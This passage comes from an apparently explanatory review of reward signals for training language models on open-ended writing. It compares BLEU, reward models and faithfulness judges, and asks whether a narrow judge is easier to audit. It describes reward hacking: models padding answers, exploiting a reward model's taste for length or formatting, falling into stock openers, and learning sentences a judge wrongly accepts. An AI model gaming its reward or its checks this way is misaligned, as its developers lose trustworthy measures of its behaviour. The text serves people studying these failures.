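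The original formula limits this because repeated keywords increase the denominator. A headline that contains the three keywords for the council's decision but mentions "library" three extra times gets 3/6 for that point instead of 1. Padding without keywords doesn't lower the content reward, so only the style checks discourage it. With both rewards, responses grew longer early in training, then shortened and levelled off, while responses from the model trained on the reward model stayed long. The large reward model in the PrefBERT experiments had a similar effect. Accuracy collapsed when Tao and colleagues trained on HERO's reward model without its verifier.

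Training with BLEU also seems to have led to less guessing than training with the reward model. When Chang and colleagues checked long answers with VeriScore, the BLEU-trained model scored higher than the model trained with the reward model on two sets of questions and about the same on a third. But an answer can resemble a correct reference and still be wrong. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model trained with BLEU and the one trained with the reward model both answered that Facebook's parent company had not changed its name, while the supervised and RLVRR models answered correctly.

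Both kinds of reward led to stock phrases. After BLEU training, 27.1 per cent of the larger Qwen model's answers began with "Certainly!", which opens fewer than 1 per cent of the references. Training on the reward model produced "Sure!" in 35.2 per cent of answers. Chang and colleagues doubt that "Certainly!" is reward hacking, since it would rarely match a reference, and suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency the model already had. The small loss of overlap did not stop the model from using the word.

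Requiring summaries to pass a faithfulness check before a reward model scores them can limit reward hacking. The model in training could still exploit the reward model's bias toward length or formatting, but only with summaries that pass the check.

### Whether a narrow judge is easier to audit

A faithfulness judge is also a learned scorer, so replacing a reward model with one may seem like little progress. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to models that check answers because such a verifier has to be strong, the model in training can exploit it, and it takes up memory, just as a reward model does. Their alternative rewards a model's reasoning by how probable it makes the reference answer. However, they trained it on answers of fewer than seven tokens, and a summary has no single correct wording whose probability would measure its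 quality well.

The objection is right about computation and exploitation, but the two kinds of scorer measure different things. Suppose a reward model gives headline B a score of 2.3 and headline A a score of 1.9. To find out whether this is a mistake, a developer has to ask people which headline they prefer, and they may well disagree. If a faithfulness judge passes B, anyone can check that verdict by reading one sentence in the newspaper and seeing that the council voted to close the library.

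This makes the judge's error rate fairly easy to estimate. If two people check 200 verdicts and find 20 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 10 per cent, with a standard error of about 2 points. If most of the mistakes involve job titles or dates, the developer can change the instructions or add a separate check, whereas correcting a reward model usually means collecting more comparisons. When checklists are ready before training, as in the method of Weng and colleagues, people can also read the criteria and remove bad ones before they affect the model.

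The labels for training such a judge also depend less on taste than preferences do, though people still get some of them wrong.

This reply has limits. It takes much longer to establish that nothing in a 40-page report supports a claim than to read one sentence about a library. The judge's error rate can also rise during training as the model learns to write kinds of sentences that the judge wrongly accepts, so an audit of the starting model's summaries soon goes out of date. Even if the judge is perfectly accurate on its narrow question, the summaries can become vague, and an audit of its verdicts would not reveal this.

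None of these studies measured how long audits take or whether they catch reward hacking earlier. The argument for narrow judges is plausible mainly because a person can check each verdict against the text it refers to.

### Small models and stronger references

Chang, Jiang and Yin and their colleagues trained models with at most 8 billion parameters. Weng and colleagues went up to 30 billion, but compared different rewards only on a 7-billion-parameter model. Frontier models already write much better than these small ones, and this difference matters most for rewards that depend on references.

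A small model can learn a lot by imitating GPT-4o-mini. But ROUGE stopped being a useful guide once summaries were better than their references, and there are early signs that BLEU has the same problem. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, training with BLEU as the reward raised the average score of both untuned Qwen models but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, from 40.9 to 39.4. RLVRR still improved the Llama model by 5.4 points.

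The developer of a frontier model can't get reference summaries from a much stronger model. Human experts could write them, but that may cost more than collecting preference labels, since comparing two summaries takes less work than writing a better one. Faithfulness checks don't need references, however well the model writes, because they compare a summary with its source.
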